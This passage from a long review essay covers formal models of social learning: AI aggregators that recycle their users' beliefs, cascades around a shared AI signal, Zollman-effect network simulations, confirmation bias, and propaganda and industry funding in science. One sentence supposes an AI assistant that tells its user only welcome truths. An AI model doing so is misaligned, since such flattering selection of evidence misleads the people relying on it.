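In this case the paper's general formula for the consensus gives the first person a final influence of (0.33 + 0.50k)/(1 + k), where k = (1 − ρ)/β. The 0.33 comes from the AI's first output, an equal average of the beliefs people held before they talked to each other, and the 0.50 comes from the network. A slow AI's output stays close to its first output for longer, so k is smaller and the result is closer to the ideal.

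The benefit of slowness therefore depends on what the AI learned first. If its first output had instead reflected beliefs after one round of conversation, everyone's belief would already have been 0.60, and the AI would have made no difference at any speed.

This example shows the effect of speed but does not prove the paper's theorem about fast updating. The AI helps here at both speeds because its training weights happen to suit the network. The theorem is about an AI whose developers do not know the network or how much each group will rely on the AI.

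### Why fast updating leaves no safe training weights

The theorem concerns two groups, a majority and a minority, whose members are more likely to link to their own group than to the other. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, and links are ten times as likely within a group as between groups. The majority should have 0.67 of the influence, but without AI it has 0.78 because its members have more connections.

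Now add an AI with training weights in proportion to the size of each group. The paper's formula gives the following values for the majority's influence:

| Reliance on the AI | No AI | Fast AI (ρ = 0.1) | Slow AI (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority 5%, minority 80% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Majority 80%, minority 5% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The group that relies heavily on the AI loses influence, because its members replace much of what they learn from each other with the AI's output. A fast AI makes learning worse in both rows, giving the majority too much influence in the top row and too little in the bottom row. Reducing the majority's training weight would therefore help in the top row and do further harm in the bottom row, and increasing it would do the reverse. So no choice of training weights makes this fast AI better than no AI in both situations. The slow AI is better than no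 AI in both.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call training weights robust if the weights reduce the learning gap at every level of segregation within a given range and for every combination of the two groups' reliance. Some range of training weights is robust if the AI updates more slowly than a threshold speed, but none is if it updates faster.

This test is demanding because an AI fails if it does harm in even one of the permitted situations, so a fast AI that fails may still help in most of them. A developer who knew roughly how much each group used the AI would have an easier task. The proof also assumes strong segregation. If the majority is twice the size of the minority, links within a group must be more than 4 times as likely as links between groups at the low end of the range, and more than 40 times as likely at the high end. The paper describes these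 bounds as sufficient for the proof rather than necessary for the result.

Weighting the training data towards the minority does not reliably help either. When both groups rely on the AI equally and only a little, giving the minority more than half the training weight helps at intermediate levels of segregation but does harm when segregation is low or high. In the two-to-one example, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight makes learning worse than it would be without AI, and the gap grows with segregation.

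### One global aggregator or several local ones

The paper also compares one global aggregator with several local ones. The model now has two topics, and each group has evidence about only one. A local aggregator learns about a topic only from the group that has evidence on it, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local aggregators reduce the learning gap on both topics, at any updating speed. They also prove that replacing the local aggregators with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic.

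The second result follows from the first by arithmetic. Let the correct answer on each topic be 1. People with no evidence on a topic start at 0, and others average in that 0 as if it were information. The consensus on a topic then equals the informed group's influence. Without AI, the two-to-one example gives a consensus of 0.78 on the majority's topic and 0.22 on the minority's. These add up to 1 because the network divides influence between the groups in the same way on both topics. A global aggregator changes the division but uses the same training weights for both topics, so the two consensus values still add up to 1.

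Local aggregators improve on both 0.78 and 0.22, so their results add up to more than 1. The global aggregator must therefore do worse on at least one topic. For example, if each group gives 30% of its weight to its own topic's aggregator and 10% to the other, and ρ is 0.5, the local results are 0.91 and 0.63.

This proof depends on the shared set of training weights, not on the size of the AI. The proof would not apply to a single large model if its developers could give more weight on each topic to the people who had evidence about it. The comparison also depends on uninformed people starting with a definite belief of 0. If they started with no opinion and others ignored them until they formed one, the global aggregator would have less misinformation to pool.

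### Users who never notice the loop

In both models, people treat the AI's output as a separate source and ignore how much of it came from them. Engineers had already studied the same mistake in online rating systems. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) describes a diner who gives a restaurant a poor rating. A second diner sees it and also rates the restaurant poorly. The first diner takes the second rating as confirmation and posts another poor one.

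The proofs show that a website administrator who knows who saw which ratings can completely remove the double counting in some networks but not in others, and they give the exact condition that the network must meet. They do not cover an administrator who doesn't know the network.

The AI's developers could easily remove the chemists' loop if they had kept the AI's previous report and knew how much each chemist trusted it. A chemist's report consists of her own measurements plus the AI's previous report, weighted by her trust in it, so subtracting that weighted report would recover her measurements exactly. Real developers would find this much harder, because text on the web seldom shows which claims the writer took from an AI or how much she believed them.

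Knowing that everyone sees the same AI prediction may not be enough to prevent a cascade. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a shared AI signal to the standard model of information cascades. People judge in turn whether a news story is true, and they count the AI's prediction only once because they know it is shared. The AI in this model also has evidence of its own. If its prediction is at least as accurate as one person's private impression, the first person follows it whatever her own impression, and a cascade begins at once.

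A slightly better AI can therefore make the crowd much less accurate. Suppose people's private impressions are right 70% of the time. If the AI is right 69% of the time, people still act on their own impressions at first, and the model's rules imply that the crowd ends up right about 80% of the time. If the AI is right 71% of the time, everyone copies it, so the crowd is also right only 71% of the time.

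Real people don't follow these rules exactly. When Lu and colleagues fitted a looser version of the model to experimental data, the average person gave the AI less weight than their own impression, but as much weight as the judgments of three to six other people. A minority gave it enough weight to follow it at once. In the paper's simulations, giving different users different AI signals helped keep the crowd's judgments informative.

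### An AI with evidence of its own

The aggregator in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues has no independent information, so it can only redistribute influence among its users. An AI that could test claims for itself might correct an error that all its users shared, which the aggregator cannot do under any choice of training weights.

In the equations of Qiu and colleagues, the AI takes measurements, but these do not change the threshold, which depends only on trust and the number of users. More accurate measurements would bring the locked-in belief closer to the truth without making it easier to revise. Qiu and colleagues name independent sources of AI capability and human fact-checking as forces against lock-in, but leave open how these would interact with the loop.

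### Whether new evidence keeps arriving

In the averaging model, no evidence arrives after the start, so an early distortion can last forever. If everyone instead gave a tenth of the weight in each round to a fresh, unbiased measurement, the influence of the starting estimates would fade away and beliefs would fluctuate around the truth. The learning gap would then no longer describe a permanent error, though a poor aggregator could still slow learning or make beliefs noisier.

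The chemists lock in even though they never stop receiving new measurements, because as they grow more confident they give those measurements almost no weight. New evidence therefore protects a community from lock-in only if its members remain willing to let it change their beliefs.

Both papers also take the supply of evidence as given, but people with a good adviser may stop looking for evidence themselves. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar present a related model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, where shared knowledge depends on human effort. If people reduce their effort readily enough as advice improves, and the advice is accurate enough, shared knowledge can eventually vanish even though each person still gets good advice. Welfare is then highest at an intermediate level of AI accuracy. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026)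 describes a similar dilemma, in which delegating a task to an AI benefits each person in the short term, but widespread delegation degrades the material that future models learn from.

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, simulated a population of 1,000 in a world where the best behaviour occasionally changes. People can either learn the best behaviour themselves, which carries a penalty and some risk of failure, or copy an AI that reflects the population's average, which carries no penalty. In the long run, about 58% of the population follows the best behaviour, the same as if nobody could copy. Copying spreads while it has the advantage, but as fewer people investigate, the AI's information becomes outdated and that advantage disappears.

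*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises a simulation in which people check the answers they copy. The population benefits from the AI, provided that people whose copied answer fails can then learn for themselves.

Neither of the two main papers appears to have drawn a published critique. Acemoglu and colleagues list several open extensions, including competing global aggregators, combinations of global and local ones, and people who choose how much to rely on each.

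## Simulations of communities that share honest evidence

Bala and Goyal's theorems show that a finite community may abandon the better theory for good, but not how often this happens. Researchers estimate how often by simulating the bandit model thousands of times, with new random results each time, and counting the runs that end with everyone favouring the better theory. Everyone in the simulations below reports honestly, so mistakes come from bad luck, from how people interpret evidence, or from what they choose to pass on.

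### Fewer links, slower but more reliable learning

Zollman compared the ring, the wheel and the complete network in communities of up to about ten scientists. In every run, theory B had a success rate of 50.1%, against 50% for theory A. Scientists who favoured B tested it 1,000 times in each round. Zollman simulated each community 10,000 times.

The ring reaches the truth most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. With ten scientists, the ring fails in about 3% of runs, and the complete network's extra links raise that to about 11%. But the complete network is much faster. At this level of difficulty, raising a credence from 0.50 to 0.9999, Zollman's threshold for a true consensus, takes about 1.15 million trials of B on average. If all ten scientists were testing B, each would see that many trials after about 115 rounds in the complete network, where she sees ten batches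 a round, and after about 380 in the ring, where she sees three.

These networks differ in more than their number of links, so Zollman also simulated every possible network of three to six scientists. For six scientists, success rates ranged from 80% to 90%, and average times from 200 to 1,400 rounds. The best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist. Sparser networks succeeded more often, as did networks in which a scientist's neighbours were not neighbours of each other. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any link would have split the community in two. The five fastest networks were complete or lacked at most three links.

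In Golub and Jackson's averaging model, unequal influence makes the consensus less accurate, and a complete network does as well as a ring. In Zollman's simulations, however, inequality in the number of neighbours was unrelated to success. He concluded that the wheel does worse than the ring because it has more links, not because one person is at the hub.

The trade-off between speed and reliability arises only when the new theory is better. If the old one is better, scientists in every network eventually learn this, and extra links just help them learn it sooner.

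### Why bad luck does more damage in a dense network

The complete network fails more often because one unlucky round can turn everyone against B at once, and testing of B then stops. A Royal Family does harm in Bala and Goyal's model for the same reason. In a ring, someone on the far side may keep testing B.

The theories are so close that about 46% of 1,000-trial batches contain more failures than successes, even though B is better. A typical unlucky batch lowers a credence of 0.50 to about 0.47. In a complete network with five people testing B, an equally unlucky round lowers everyone's credence from 0.50 to about 0.44.

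Zollman checked this explanation by comparing 100 runs of the complete six-person network with 100 runs of the most reliable six-person network. After a disappointing round, about four times as many people changed theory in the complete network. When only one scientist was still testing B, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round. Both communities had received only one new batch at that point, so the difference must have come from the credences people already held. These were closer to 0.5 in the complete network, so a single bad result could make someone switch theories.

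### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman reported that the ranking of the three networks stayed the same however he varied the gap between the theories. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) tested this over a much wider range (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*). They compared rings and complete networks of 4 to 100 scientists, let B succeed up to 70% of the time, and ran each combination at least 10,000 times. They named the ring's advantage the "Zollman effect" and did not find it in most of the cases they tried. They never saw the complete network do better than the ring, so the ring may still have an advantage too small for their simulations to detect.

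The table shows how quickly the problem becomes easier for ten scientists who each run 1,000 trials per round. The two middle columns follow from the model's rules.

| B's success rate | Batches with more failures than successes | Credence after one average batch, starting from 0.50 | Ring's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | 0.502 | about 8 points |
| 51% | 25% | 0.69 | under 2 points |
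| 52.5% | 5% | 0.993 | none |

In the bottom row, one ordinary study nearly settles the question, so there is little bad luck for a sparse network to contain.

Rosenstock and colleagues found that the effect grows again when each round has fewer trials. In this model, the information in a study depends on the number of trials multiplied by the square of e, so ten trials at e = 0.01 are as informative as 1,000 at e = 0.001. By the same rule, if a new treatment worked for 55% of patients instead of 50%, studies of 40 patients each would be as informative as those in the middle row, where the effect is already small.

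Larger communities also have less to gain from sparse networks. With 100 scientists and B at 50.1%, scientists in the complete network found the truth in 99.12% of runs, and those in the ring found it in every run. The complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring took 1,977. A community that chose the ring would wait about a hundred times as long to remove a less than 1% risk of missing the truth.

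One reply is that hard problems are the ones that matter. Questions that a few studies can settle do not stay controversial for long, so a field's lasting disputes may well lie in the range where the effect appears. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (Gabriel and O'Connor 2022) keeps B's advantage at a tenth of a percentage point to create a problem that might challenge a community.

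This is a fair reason to study the effect, but a weaker argument for restricting communication. When the theories are this close, choosing the wrong treatment means one fewer success per thousand patients. The error matters more if the aim is to learn which theory is true, because a false theory may mislead later researchers even if it performs almost as well. Real problems can also be hard for reasons that the model omits, such as the unsuitable stain in Palmer's study of ulcers.

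Rosenstock and colleagues add that it would be odd to restrict data sharing where data are scarce. A community could instead let everyone see all the evidence but require more of it before anyone accepts or drops a theory.

Rosenstock and colleagues describe Zollman's simulations as "how-potentially" models, which identify something that might happen in real communities and is worth looking for. In their view, such a result deserves more confidence if it survives changes to the model, or if there is good reason to think that a real field meets its conditions. The Zollman effect does not survive such changes well, and nobody knows which fields meet its conditions. In all the models they discussed, however, a community needs to keep different approaches alive for a while before it converges.

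### Stubbornness and exploration

Researchers call this temporary variety transient diversity. Sparse communication is one way to produce it, and stubbornness is another.

Rosenstock and colleagues describe a version of the model that Zollman published in 2010, in which scientists are uncertain about the success rates of both theories. Each scientist starts with an opinion equivalent to having already seen between zero and four successes and between zero and four failures of each theory. These opinions change easily. If a scientist's opinion of B is worth two successes and two failures, and she then sees 480 successes in 1,000 trials, her estimate of B's success rate falls from 0.50 to 0.48. If her opinion had been worth 3,500 of each, her estimate would have fallen only to 0.4975.

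When scientists start with weak opinions, the ring again does best and the complete network worst. The order reverses when their starting opinions can carry as much weight as several thousand results. Stubborn scientists in a complete network do not give up on a theory after one bad round, and they see enough data to agree eventually. In a ring, they see too little data to overcome their starting opinions, and many communities still disagree after 10,000 rounds. Stubbornness and sparse communication each help separately, but together they can keep a community from agreeing for thousands of rounds.

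Scientists can also keep gathering evidence on a theory by testing it occasionally even when they think it is worse. Kummerfeld and Zollman simulated eight scientists who usually chose the option with the better record but sometimes explored by trying the other one. The ring did better when they rarely explored, but the complete network did better when they explored often, because someone was always testing both options and more communication simply spread the results. Rosenstock and colleagues repeated this comparison with exploration rates of 5% and 35%. Both differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognise.

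### Moderate confirmation bias

Gabriel and O’Connor asked whether confirmation bias could have a similar benefit. Their scientists always accept their own results but may ignore a colleague's. The chance that a scientist accepts a colleague's result is:

chance of acceptance = λ^t

Here λ is the probability she gave that exact result before seeing it, and t is her intolerance, from 0 to 1. If λ is 0.05, she accepts the result 100% of the time when t is 0, 22% when t is 0.5, and 5% when t is 1.

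In several kinds of network, the more intolerant the scientists were, the more often the community agreed on the better theory. This bias kept people working on theories they would otherwise have dropped, which allowed more time for supporting evidence to emerge. It also delayed consensus, sometimes greatly, and made little difference when the problem was easy.

The community may be benefiting simply because its members communicate less, as in Zollman's ring, rather than because of bias itself. Any exact result of 1,000 trials is unlikely. Even a scientist who is certain that a theory succeeds half the time gives exactly 500 successes a probability of only 2.5%. If t is 1, she will therefore ignore almost everything her colleagues report, including results that fit her beliefs.

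A second version of the model partly addresses this worry. Its scientists consider only which theory a result favours and how likely they think that theory is to be better. When t is 1, a scientist who gives B an 80% chance of being better accepts about 80% of the results that favour B and 20% of those that favour A. Higher intolerance again led to the right consensus more often, so the benefit does not depend on ignoring nearly all results.

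This result depends on scientists remaining open to persuasion. In a third version of the model, they rejected any result they considered less probable than a fixed threshold. Some communities then split permanently into camps that weren't persuaded by each other's data. With a strict threshold, fewer scientists ended up with true beliefs than in a community without bias. A mild threshold made little difference, and in some communities it helped slightly.

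Gabriel and O'Connor compare their result with an argument by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who think confirmation bias can help a group because people on each side build the best case for their own view and then judge the other side's. The simulated scientists exchange no arguments, so the result does not test that idea. In the simulations, biased scientists instead help the group by continuing to collect data.

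### Choosing how to keep a field diverse

All these methods delay agreement, so the choice between them depends on their other drawbacks. In *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025) compared network density with community size, the strength of initial beliefs, methods of learning, and weak ties between groups. They found that reducing the number of links is only one way to avoid settling too early on a bad theory, and that greater accuracy often requires a lot of resources.

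Restricting communication is hard to justify as a policy because it deprives people of useful data, and its organisers would need to know in advance that the problem was hard enough for the restriction to help. Temporary isolation can still prevent one team's mistake from influencing others. For this reason, four teams on the Event Horizon Telescope project worked separately on images of a black hole before comparing them. They were checking a single result in several ways rather than dividing their efforts between rival theories.

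Stubbornness and confirmation bias are also poor ways to keep less popular theories under study, because nobody can set them at the helpful level and they can produce permanent disagreement. In science, Gabriel and O'Connor see more promise in funding bodies, which can pay some people to pursue less popular theories while everyone still reads all the evidence. A funder could put most of its money into the leading theory and reserve a small share for its rivals. This would resemble a single gambler occasionally trying other options, except that different laboratories would do the exploring.

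Funders would still have to judge which neglected theories deserve support, and experts often disagree about that. A weighted lottery could help by giving favoured proposals a better chance without excluding the others. Researchers who take on unpopular theories also risk their careers, so they may need longer grants or other compensation. In medicine there is also an ethical limit, because doctors should not enrol patients in a trial of a treatment they firmly believe is worse. Businesses fund much research for their own reasons, so no public funder can set the balance for a whole field.

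Outside science, there may be nobody to coordinate exploration. Gabriel and O'Connor suggest that in that case ordinary confirmation bias may provide some diversity that better methods cannot.

### When scientists read the same results differently

In the bandit model, all scientists agree on what a result means. *Scientific Disagreements and the Diagnosticity of Evidence* (Michelini, Osorio and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. In its model, every scientist sees every result, and new results keep arriving whatever the scientists believe, so a community cannot get stuck in error by abandoning a theory. The hypothesis is true, but the scientists disagree about how strongly a result supports it. After each experiment, they discuss their interpretations with colleagues whose views are close enough to their own, and each adopts the average interpretation of that group.

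Suppose that 50% of results will be positive if a hypothesis is true and 60% if it is false. Gita knows this, but Hugo wrongly thinks that a true hypothesis would give 65% positive results. Both start with a credence of 0.50 that the hypothesis is true. When 50% of the results are positive, Hugo counts this as evidence against the hypothesis, because 50% is closer to 60% than to 65%.

| | After 10 results, 5 positive | After 100 results, 50 positive |
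|---|---|---|
| Gita's credence | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Hugo's credence | 0.43 | 0.06 |

Now suppose they discuss methods only with people whose credence is within 0.3 of their own. If the first experiment has ten results, their credences are still close enough for them to talk. They average their expectations to 57.5%, reassess the evidence and both find that it supports the hypothesis. If the first experiment has 100 results, their credences are too far apart. Hugo keeps his mistaken interpretation, and each new experiment makes him more certain that the hypothesis is false.

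In simulations with 50 scientists, Michelini and colleagues found that larger experiments made lasting disagreement more likely when scientists would discuss interpretations that differed moderately from their own but not ones that differed greatly. Most of this effect came from increasing the experiments from 5 results to 25. When scientists were willing to talk to almost anyone, or to almost no one, the size of the experiments had little effect.

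The whole community agreed on the wrong answer in fewer than 5% of runs for nearly all settings, so communities that failed usually stalled instead. Smaller experiments made false consensus more common in a small range of settings. They also tended to make agreement slower.

Discussion helps in this model partly because Michelini and colleagues draw people's initial interpretations evenly from around the correct one, so averaging tends to remove errors. As in Golub and Jackson's model, averaging would not remove a mistake that everyone shared.

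### Sharing evidence, beliefs or verdicts

Zollman's scientists share data, and Michelini and colleagues' scientists also share interpretations. Some other models let people share only a belief or a verdict. To compare these kinds of communication directly, Assaad, in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, put them into one simulation. Ten agents each ran one test a round for 100 rounds to find out whether a hypothesis was true, as in fact it was. Each test pointed the right way with a fixed probability between 51% and 90%. Assaad then followed four versions of the community, all with the same test results:

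- In one, nobody communicated.
- In another, agents passed on their latest test result.
- In a third, each agent's belief was halfway between what her own tests supported and the average belief of her neighbours.
- In the last, agents told their neighbours only "yes" or "no", and a listener gave each answer as much weight as one test.

When everyone interpreted evidence correctly, sharing test results worked best, averaging came next, and both beat working alone. There was no Zollman effect, and there could not be one in this set-up. Agents test the hypothesis in every round whatever they believe, so unlucky results cannot stop them from gathering evidence.

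Only the community that exchanged verdicts ever agreed on the wrong answer, and it often did so. Suppose an agent has just two neighbours and both say "no". In each round she receives two unfavourable reports and at most one favourable test, so her credence keeps falling however good her own results are. Her own "no" then helps to keep her neighbours in error, so the group stays locked in to the wrong answer even though everyone is still collecting evidence. The verdicts are redundant because they largely repeat earlier ones.

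The ranking changed when agents misjudged the strength of evidence. Assaad gave each agent a personal bias that multiplied every likelihood ratio by a number between about 0.90 and 1.11. When tests are right only 51% of the time, a multiplier of 0.999 is enough to make the evidence as a whole seem to count against the truth. Nearly half the agents have a multiplier low enough to have this effect, and more data make them surer of the wrong answer. On such hard problems, sharing test results did worse than not communicating, and averaging did best because the biases largely cancelled out.

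Assaad concludes that a model of this kind supports only conditional claims, such as that communication can drown out evidence if scientists share only their verdicts. A modeller who wants to advise real scientists must show either that they communicate as the model assumes or that the result holds for other kinds of communication. The advice to share less meets neither condition, because real scientists exchange data, opinions and verdicts all at once, and these had quite different effects even in this simple community.

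The verdicts in Assaad's simulation are also cruder than most real ones. The agents never learn which neighbours are reliable, and they cannot say how sure they are. The simulation is therefore better evidence against counting how many colleagues hold each view than against listening to their conclusions.

### Keeping track of rival theories

A scientist may hold beliefs about what a theory predicts and about how likely it is to be right. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) separated these two kinds of belief. Their "pluralist" agents keep a set of predictions for each rival theory and track how well each theory is doing. Their "monist" agents have a single set of predictions, which they adjust as evidence arrives.

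The simulations use a simplified version of an eighteenth-century dispute about combustion. According to the phlogiston theory, a burning solid releases a substance called phlogiston and should become lighter, while according to the oxygen theory it takes up oxygen and should become heavier. In one simulation, 16 pluralist agents see solids lose mass for 80 rounds and then gain mass. They keep favouring phlogiston for a while, become uncertain, and then switch to oxygen. Monist agents would only revise their estimate of the change in mass, with no sign that their explanation had changed.

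In another simulation, solids gain mass throughout, but eight agents observe only the change in mass and eight observe only how much gas the solid absorbs. Both theories start with the same prediction about gas, so the gas observers have little direct evidence for choosing between them. When the groups share only what each theory predicts, the gas observers come to favour phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen. When they also share how strongly they support each theory, both groups favour oxygen.

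Another simulation had four agents with full evidence and 20 with only weak evidence about gas and mass. After the evidence began to favour oxygen, the 20 became almost certain of the oxygen theory if agents shared their support for each theory. If agents kept that support private, the 20 did not become almost certain within the simulation's 600 rounds. When agents shared only their predictions, the 20 predicted slightly more accurately but moved towards oxygen even more slowly than they did without any communication. A likely reason is that colleagues' estimates helped them adjust the phlogiston theory to fit the new facts, so later observations counted less against it.

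Differences between the two simulations may explain why sharing conclusions did harm in Assaad's but good in this one. The pluralist agents share degrees of support, not just "yes" or "no", and move only 2% of the way towards the average support in each round, whereas Assaad's agents treat every verdict as a new test. The well-informed pluralist agents also happened to be right. Sharing support spreads whatever view the influential members hold, so it could have spread a mistake.

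Hallgren and colleagues tentatively answer "no" to the question in their title. The criticism applies most clearly to models like DeGroot's, where people hold only an estimate. The scientists in Zollman's model have a credence that B is better rather than worse, so they already track two rival hypotheses, though very simple ones.

The simulations do not show that pluralism leads to more discoveries, because Hallgren and colleagues supply both theories in advance and the agents neither invent new ones nor choose their own experiments. The agents therefore cannot abandon a theory by ceasing to test it, which is how Zollman's communities fail. Hallgren and colleagues propose letting agents choose their experiments as the next step. They also suggest that a language model would pass on estimates but no verdict if it summarised what each theory predicts without tracking which one the evidence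 favours. They have not tested whether real language models behave this way.

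## Simulations with biased evidence, distrust and conformity

In Zollman's model, scientists report honestly and give every colleague's data full weight. Real fields also contain companies with products to sell, and researchers who distrust one another or want to conform. Modellers have added these complications to the bandit model one at a time to make the effect of each easier to see.

### A laboratory that never changes its mind

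Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner introduced the "intransigently biased agent" in a 2015 paper. As O'Connor and Weatherall describe it, this agent tests only the worse theory and gets an artificially high success rate. It keeps doing this regardless of what others find. A company that always tested its own drug on unusually healthy patients would behave like this.

If the other scientists believe everything they read, they may never settle the question. Suppose the better drug works for 60% of patients and the worse one for 50%, but the biased laboratory reports 65% for the worse one. Ten honest scientists, who start out unsure about both drugs, see everybody's results. While they use the better drug, all new data on the worse one come from the biased laboratory, so its apparent success rate rises above 60% and they switch to it. Their own trials then lower that rate, and they switch back.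 In the long run they use the worse drug in about 5% of rounds, just enough to keep its apparent success rate at 60%.

In a ring, only the two scientists beside the biased laboratory see its results, but each has to correct them alone and so uses the worse drug in half of all rounds. The average across all ten scientists is therefore 10% of rounds instead of 5%. Similarly, according to Weatherall and colleagues, Holman and Bruner found in simulations that scientists facing a biased agent do best when they are highly connected, the opposite of the Zollman effect.

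Holman and Bruner then let scientists choose whom to trust. Each scientist gives every colleague a weight, and lowers it when a statistical test shows that the colleague's results would be very unlikely if the scientist's own beliefs were right. This improved the community's beliefs significantly, and it worked better with large studies because they make bias easier to detect. If a drug works half the time, an honest laboratory gets 13 or more successes in 20 trials about 13% of the time, so a biased report of 13 looks unremarkable, but it would practically never get 650 or more in 1,000.

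The defence fails for scientists who hear from the biased laboratory first. A scientist who has heard mostly from that laboratory expects a success rate near 65%, so she finds the honest reports suspicious. This happened to some of the simulated scientists, and the community split.

### Paying honest scientists whose methods suit the funder

A company can also bias a field without producing any skewed results itself. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) illustrates this with an example from heart medicine. In the 1970s, cardiologists knew that an irregular heartbeat came before most heart attacks, and some hoped that drugs to suppress it would save lives. Bernard Lown at Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs might be dangerous, and his group judged them by counting deaths. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether they suppressed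 irregular beats, which took days or weeks to measure instead of years.

Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate such drugs, and they cancelled Winkle's contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects. Morganroth held the same views before and after he took industry money. By the mid-1980s his measure was the default, even among researchers with no industry funding.

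In 1989, a large trial that counted deaths reported its results. According to Wiki Journal Club's summary, 8.3% of the patients taking either of two of the drugs died over about ten months, compared with 3.5% of those taking a placebo. A drug that suppresses irregular beats does well on Morganroth's measure whether or not it keeps patients alive, so the favourable studies provided almost no evidence about survival, which was the question that mattered.

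Holman and Bruner's model has 20 scientists who choose between giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, and withholding it, which succeeds 50% of the time. Each scientist's method has its own bias, and some methods make the drug look like the better choice. Occasionally a scientist leaves, and her replacement learns a method from one of the others. Scientists who run more trials are more likely to be the one she learns from. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than three percentage points. The scientists reason correctly but ignore who pays them.

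We can see how this works by calculating whose methods newcomers learn. Suppose there are 20 scientists, who each run 75 trials a round on average and never more than 100. Four of them use methods that suit the company. Any grant from the company or a public agency pays for 100 more trials.

| Funding | Chance that a newcomer learns a method that suits the company |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Company funds its four | 37% |
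| Agency also funds everyone who runs more than 120 trials | 48% |
| Agency ignores company-funded trials and funds the more productive half of each group | 31% |

In the third row, only the company's four scientists run enough trials to qualify, so public money doubles their advantage. Holman and Bruner conclude that independent funding makes the problem worse unless it is restricted. The restriction in the last row helps in this example but leaves the chance well above 20%.

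In their simulations, even modest company funding made the community much less likely to settle on the better choice, and larger amounts reduced the chance further. Funding had no effect when everyone used the same method, because the company works by selecting among researchers with different methods.

The community locks in on the wrong answer once nearly everyone has learned the method that favors it, because further trials then make that answer look more certain. Testing for unusual results would not help, since by then the accurate results are the unusual ones. In the real case, a trial that used a different measure broke the lock-in, and several industry-funded researchers played leading roles in that trial.

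### Passing on only the convenient results

In Weatherall and colleagues' model of selective sharing, one of the tobacco industry practices described earlier, scientists test theory B and share their results as usual. A separate group of policy makers runs no tests, but each member sees the results of some of the scientists. The policy makers start sceptical, with credences in B below 0.5. A propagandist sees every result and sends the policy makers all those that happen to favour A, the worse theory.

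In many settings, the scientists all reach a credence above 0.99 in the better theory while the policy makers become almost certain of the worse one. The scientists are not misled because the propagandist never sends them anything. Each new round of research gives the propagandist more to send to the policy makers, so they stay misled.

The strategy depends on studies in which B happens to fail more often than it succeeds, and small studies are more likely to turn out this way. The table shows the effect for a field that runs 10,000 trials of B when B succeeds 51% of the time. However the field divides these trials into studies, they produce on average 5,100 successes and 4,900 failures, a surplus of 200 successes.

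| How the field divides its trials | Studies with more failures than successes | Surplus failures in those studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 studies of 10 trials | 35% | about 1,130 |
| 10 studies of 1,000 trials | 25% | about 50 |
| 1 study of 10,000 trials | 2% | about 1 |

In the top row, a policy maker could read every study and still reach the wrong conclusion, because she counts the unlucky studies twice. She sees 200 surplus successes in the full record and then 1,130 surplus failures in the propagandist's letters. If she noticed the repeats, the letters would add no new evidence and she would learn the truth. Discarding repeats gives less protection to someone who follows only half the scientists. She would still be left with about 100 surplus successes from the scientists and 565 surplus failures that she has seen only in the letters.

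In Weatherall and colleagues' simulations, policy makers did better when they followed more scientists. Removing double counting weakened the propagandist's influence, most of all on policy makers who followed many scientists. But if each policy maker can follow only a fixed number of scientists, enlarging the field often leaves policy makers worse off, because they get no more direct evidence while the propagandist has more studies that point the wrong way by chance to choose from.

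A slow scientific debate can also harm policy makers. When the propagandist's letters outweigh the scientists' reports, every extra round moves policy makers further from the truth, so they do better if the scientists are in a complete network and agree quickly. Weatherall and colleagues found this when B succeeded 55% of the time and each study had five trials. With a success rate of 70% and 20 trials per study, the reports outweighed the letters, and a ring network, in which scientists agree more slowly, gave policy makers more time to learn.

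If the propagandist turns to biased production and runs its own trials, it does best to split them into the smallest studies possible. For a theory that works 51% of the time, 1,000 single-trial studies would produce about 490 failures, which the propagandist could publish while hiding the 510 or so successes. But running trials costs money, and readers may discount research that a company paid for. A large field working on a hard problem produces some misleading results by chance, without the propagandist having to pay for them, so passing those on is often more effective.

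Someone who doesn't intend to mislead can have a similar but milder effect. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one study on each side in every round, much as American broadcasting rules required on controversial topics from 1949 to 1987. Policy makers still moved towards the truth, because the favourable studies were slightly stronger on average, but slowly. With ten-trial studies and a success rate of 51%, a balanced pair has on average about 0.1 more successes than failures, compared with 0.4 for a randomly chosen pair, so balance makes learning about four times slower. An AI assistant that told its user only welcome truths would also be selecting from genuine evidence (see "Models of an adviser that confirms what the researcher believes").

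The most promising defence may be to leave the propagandist less material. Weatherall and colleagues recommend that funders pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones, or that scientists combine small studies before publishing. This conflicts with current incentives, since researchers advance by publishing often. In Michelini and colleagues' model, larger experiments also sometimes made lasting disagreement among scientists more likely.

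### Distrusting people who disagree

A reader who knows some sources are biased may trust people less when she thinks they are wrong. O'Connor and Weatherall show that this habit can split a community of honest people.

A dispute over how to treat Lyme disease inspired the model. Some doctors treat persistent symptoms with long courses of antibiotics and cite animal studies in which the infection survived treatment. Most other doctors cite controlled trials in which long courses did not help patients. Both sides want patients to recover and can read the same papers, but the second group regards the first as quacks, and the first accuses the second of serving industry.

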